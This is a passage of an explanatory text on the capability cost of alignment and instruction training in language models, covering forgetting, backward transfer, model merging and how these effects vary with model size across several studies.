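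OpenAI saw a similar effect within a single model size when it trained the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for twice as long as usual. The model scored above GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP early in training but slightly below it by the end, so mixing in pretraining text had delayed the alignment tax but not prevented it.

Lin and colleagues reduced the tax by averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF. Such methods, called model merging, may not work everywhere. Harmon and colleagues tested them across several kinds of later training and found that they did not reliably prevent forgetting.

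### Base and instruct models in open families

Developers of open models often release a base version and an instruct version (one trained to follow instructions) at several sizes. Harmon and colleagues used such releases from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder families, with 12 public benchmarks. They compared the two versions question by question. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the later training and incorrectly afterwards. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that changed from incorrect to correct. The alignment tax is the difference between them:

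tax = F − BT

If a model loses 15% of the answers and gains another 15%, its tax is zero, even though almost a third of its results have changed. Some of the changes are only lucky or unlucky guesses. For questions with k options and accuracies a₁ before and a₂ after, the expected share of changes in each direction from guessing is

(1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

With four options and 60% accuracy both times, this is 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or 5.3%. Subtracting it leaves 9.7% each for forgetting and backward transfer. The correction reduces both by the same amount, so it normally doesn't change the tax.

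Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, and more on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it substantially improved performance in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. The researchers gave the base models a few worked examples to teach them the answer format, which partly corrects for the elicitation problem in Anthropic's zero-shot tests. Even so, they thought the gains came mostly from making existing knowledge easier to draw out.

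Larger models forgot less, as Bai and colleagues would have expected, but whether the tax shrinks also depends on backward transfer. According to the paper's main text, backward transfer rises with model size, but according to the figure caption and the summary, it falls. If it rises as forgetting falls, the tax must shrink or the bonus must grow. If both fall, the tax or bonus could change in either direction. For example, a small model with 12% forgetting and 14% backward transfer has a bonus of 2 points, while a large one with 6% and 7% has a bonus of only 1.

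The models in each family share a developer and a general design, but their training may differ. A company can give its small models different post-training data from its large ones, or more of it. This makes the study weaker evidence about the effect of size alone, though it is still good evidence about the products people use.

Thede and colleagues did use the same training recipe at every size. They further trained seven models, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical material mixed with general examples. They used two methods, instruction fine-tuning on 60,000 examples and direct preference optimization (DPO) on 126,000 comparisons. DPO learns from comparisons without a separate preference model. They then measured changes in knowledge, reasoning, default behaviour and the ability to follow required formats.

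Instruction fine-tuning caused the largest losses. DPO caused smaller ones, and when it came after instruction fine-tuning, it recovered some of what the models had lost. The pattern of losses differed between the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families but did not depend consistently on size. Even the largest model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen, could lose a great deal in one area. After legal training, it improved by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%, a drop that would not show up in an average over English exam questions.

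This design isolates the effect of size better than a comparison of released models does. But all seven models had already been through instruction training, so the experiment measures how much capability an assistant loses when adapted to a profession, not how much a base model loses when trained to be an assistant. The parameter counts are also not fully comparable, because the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

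In another controlled experiment, forgetting got worse with size. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, reports that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters on a series of instruction tasks, and that the larger ones lost more domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Harmon and colleagues put the MMLU loss at about 10%. They found much less forgetting in widely used models than in experiments like this one, and attributed the gap to differences between research setups and how developers train in practice. The survey adds that some of the measured forgetting is "spurious", since a model can forget how to do a task but keep the underlying knowledge.

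Alignment training has made models worse at predicting human behaviour, and greater size has not removed this effect. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base and post-trained models by the probability they gave to people's actual responses. The base model did better in almost every pairing, across families and sizes, though the average difference was small for instruction-tuned models, at 0.11 standard deviations. Anthropic's RLHF-trained models had a similar weakness in predicting Stack Overflow answers, with no reported exception for the largest. In the Qwen family, the gap between base and instruct models widened with each generation as the base models became better at predicting people.
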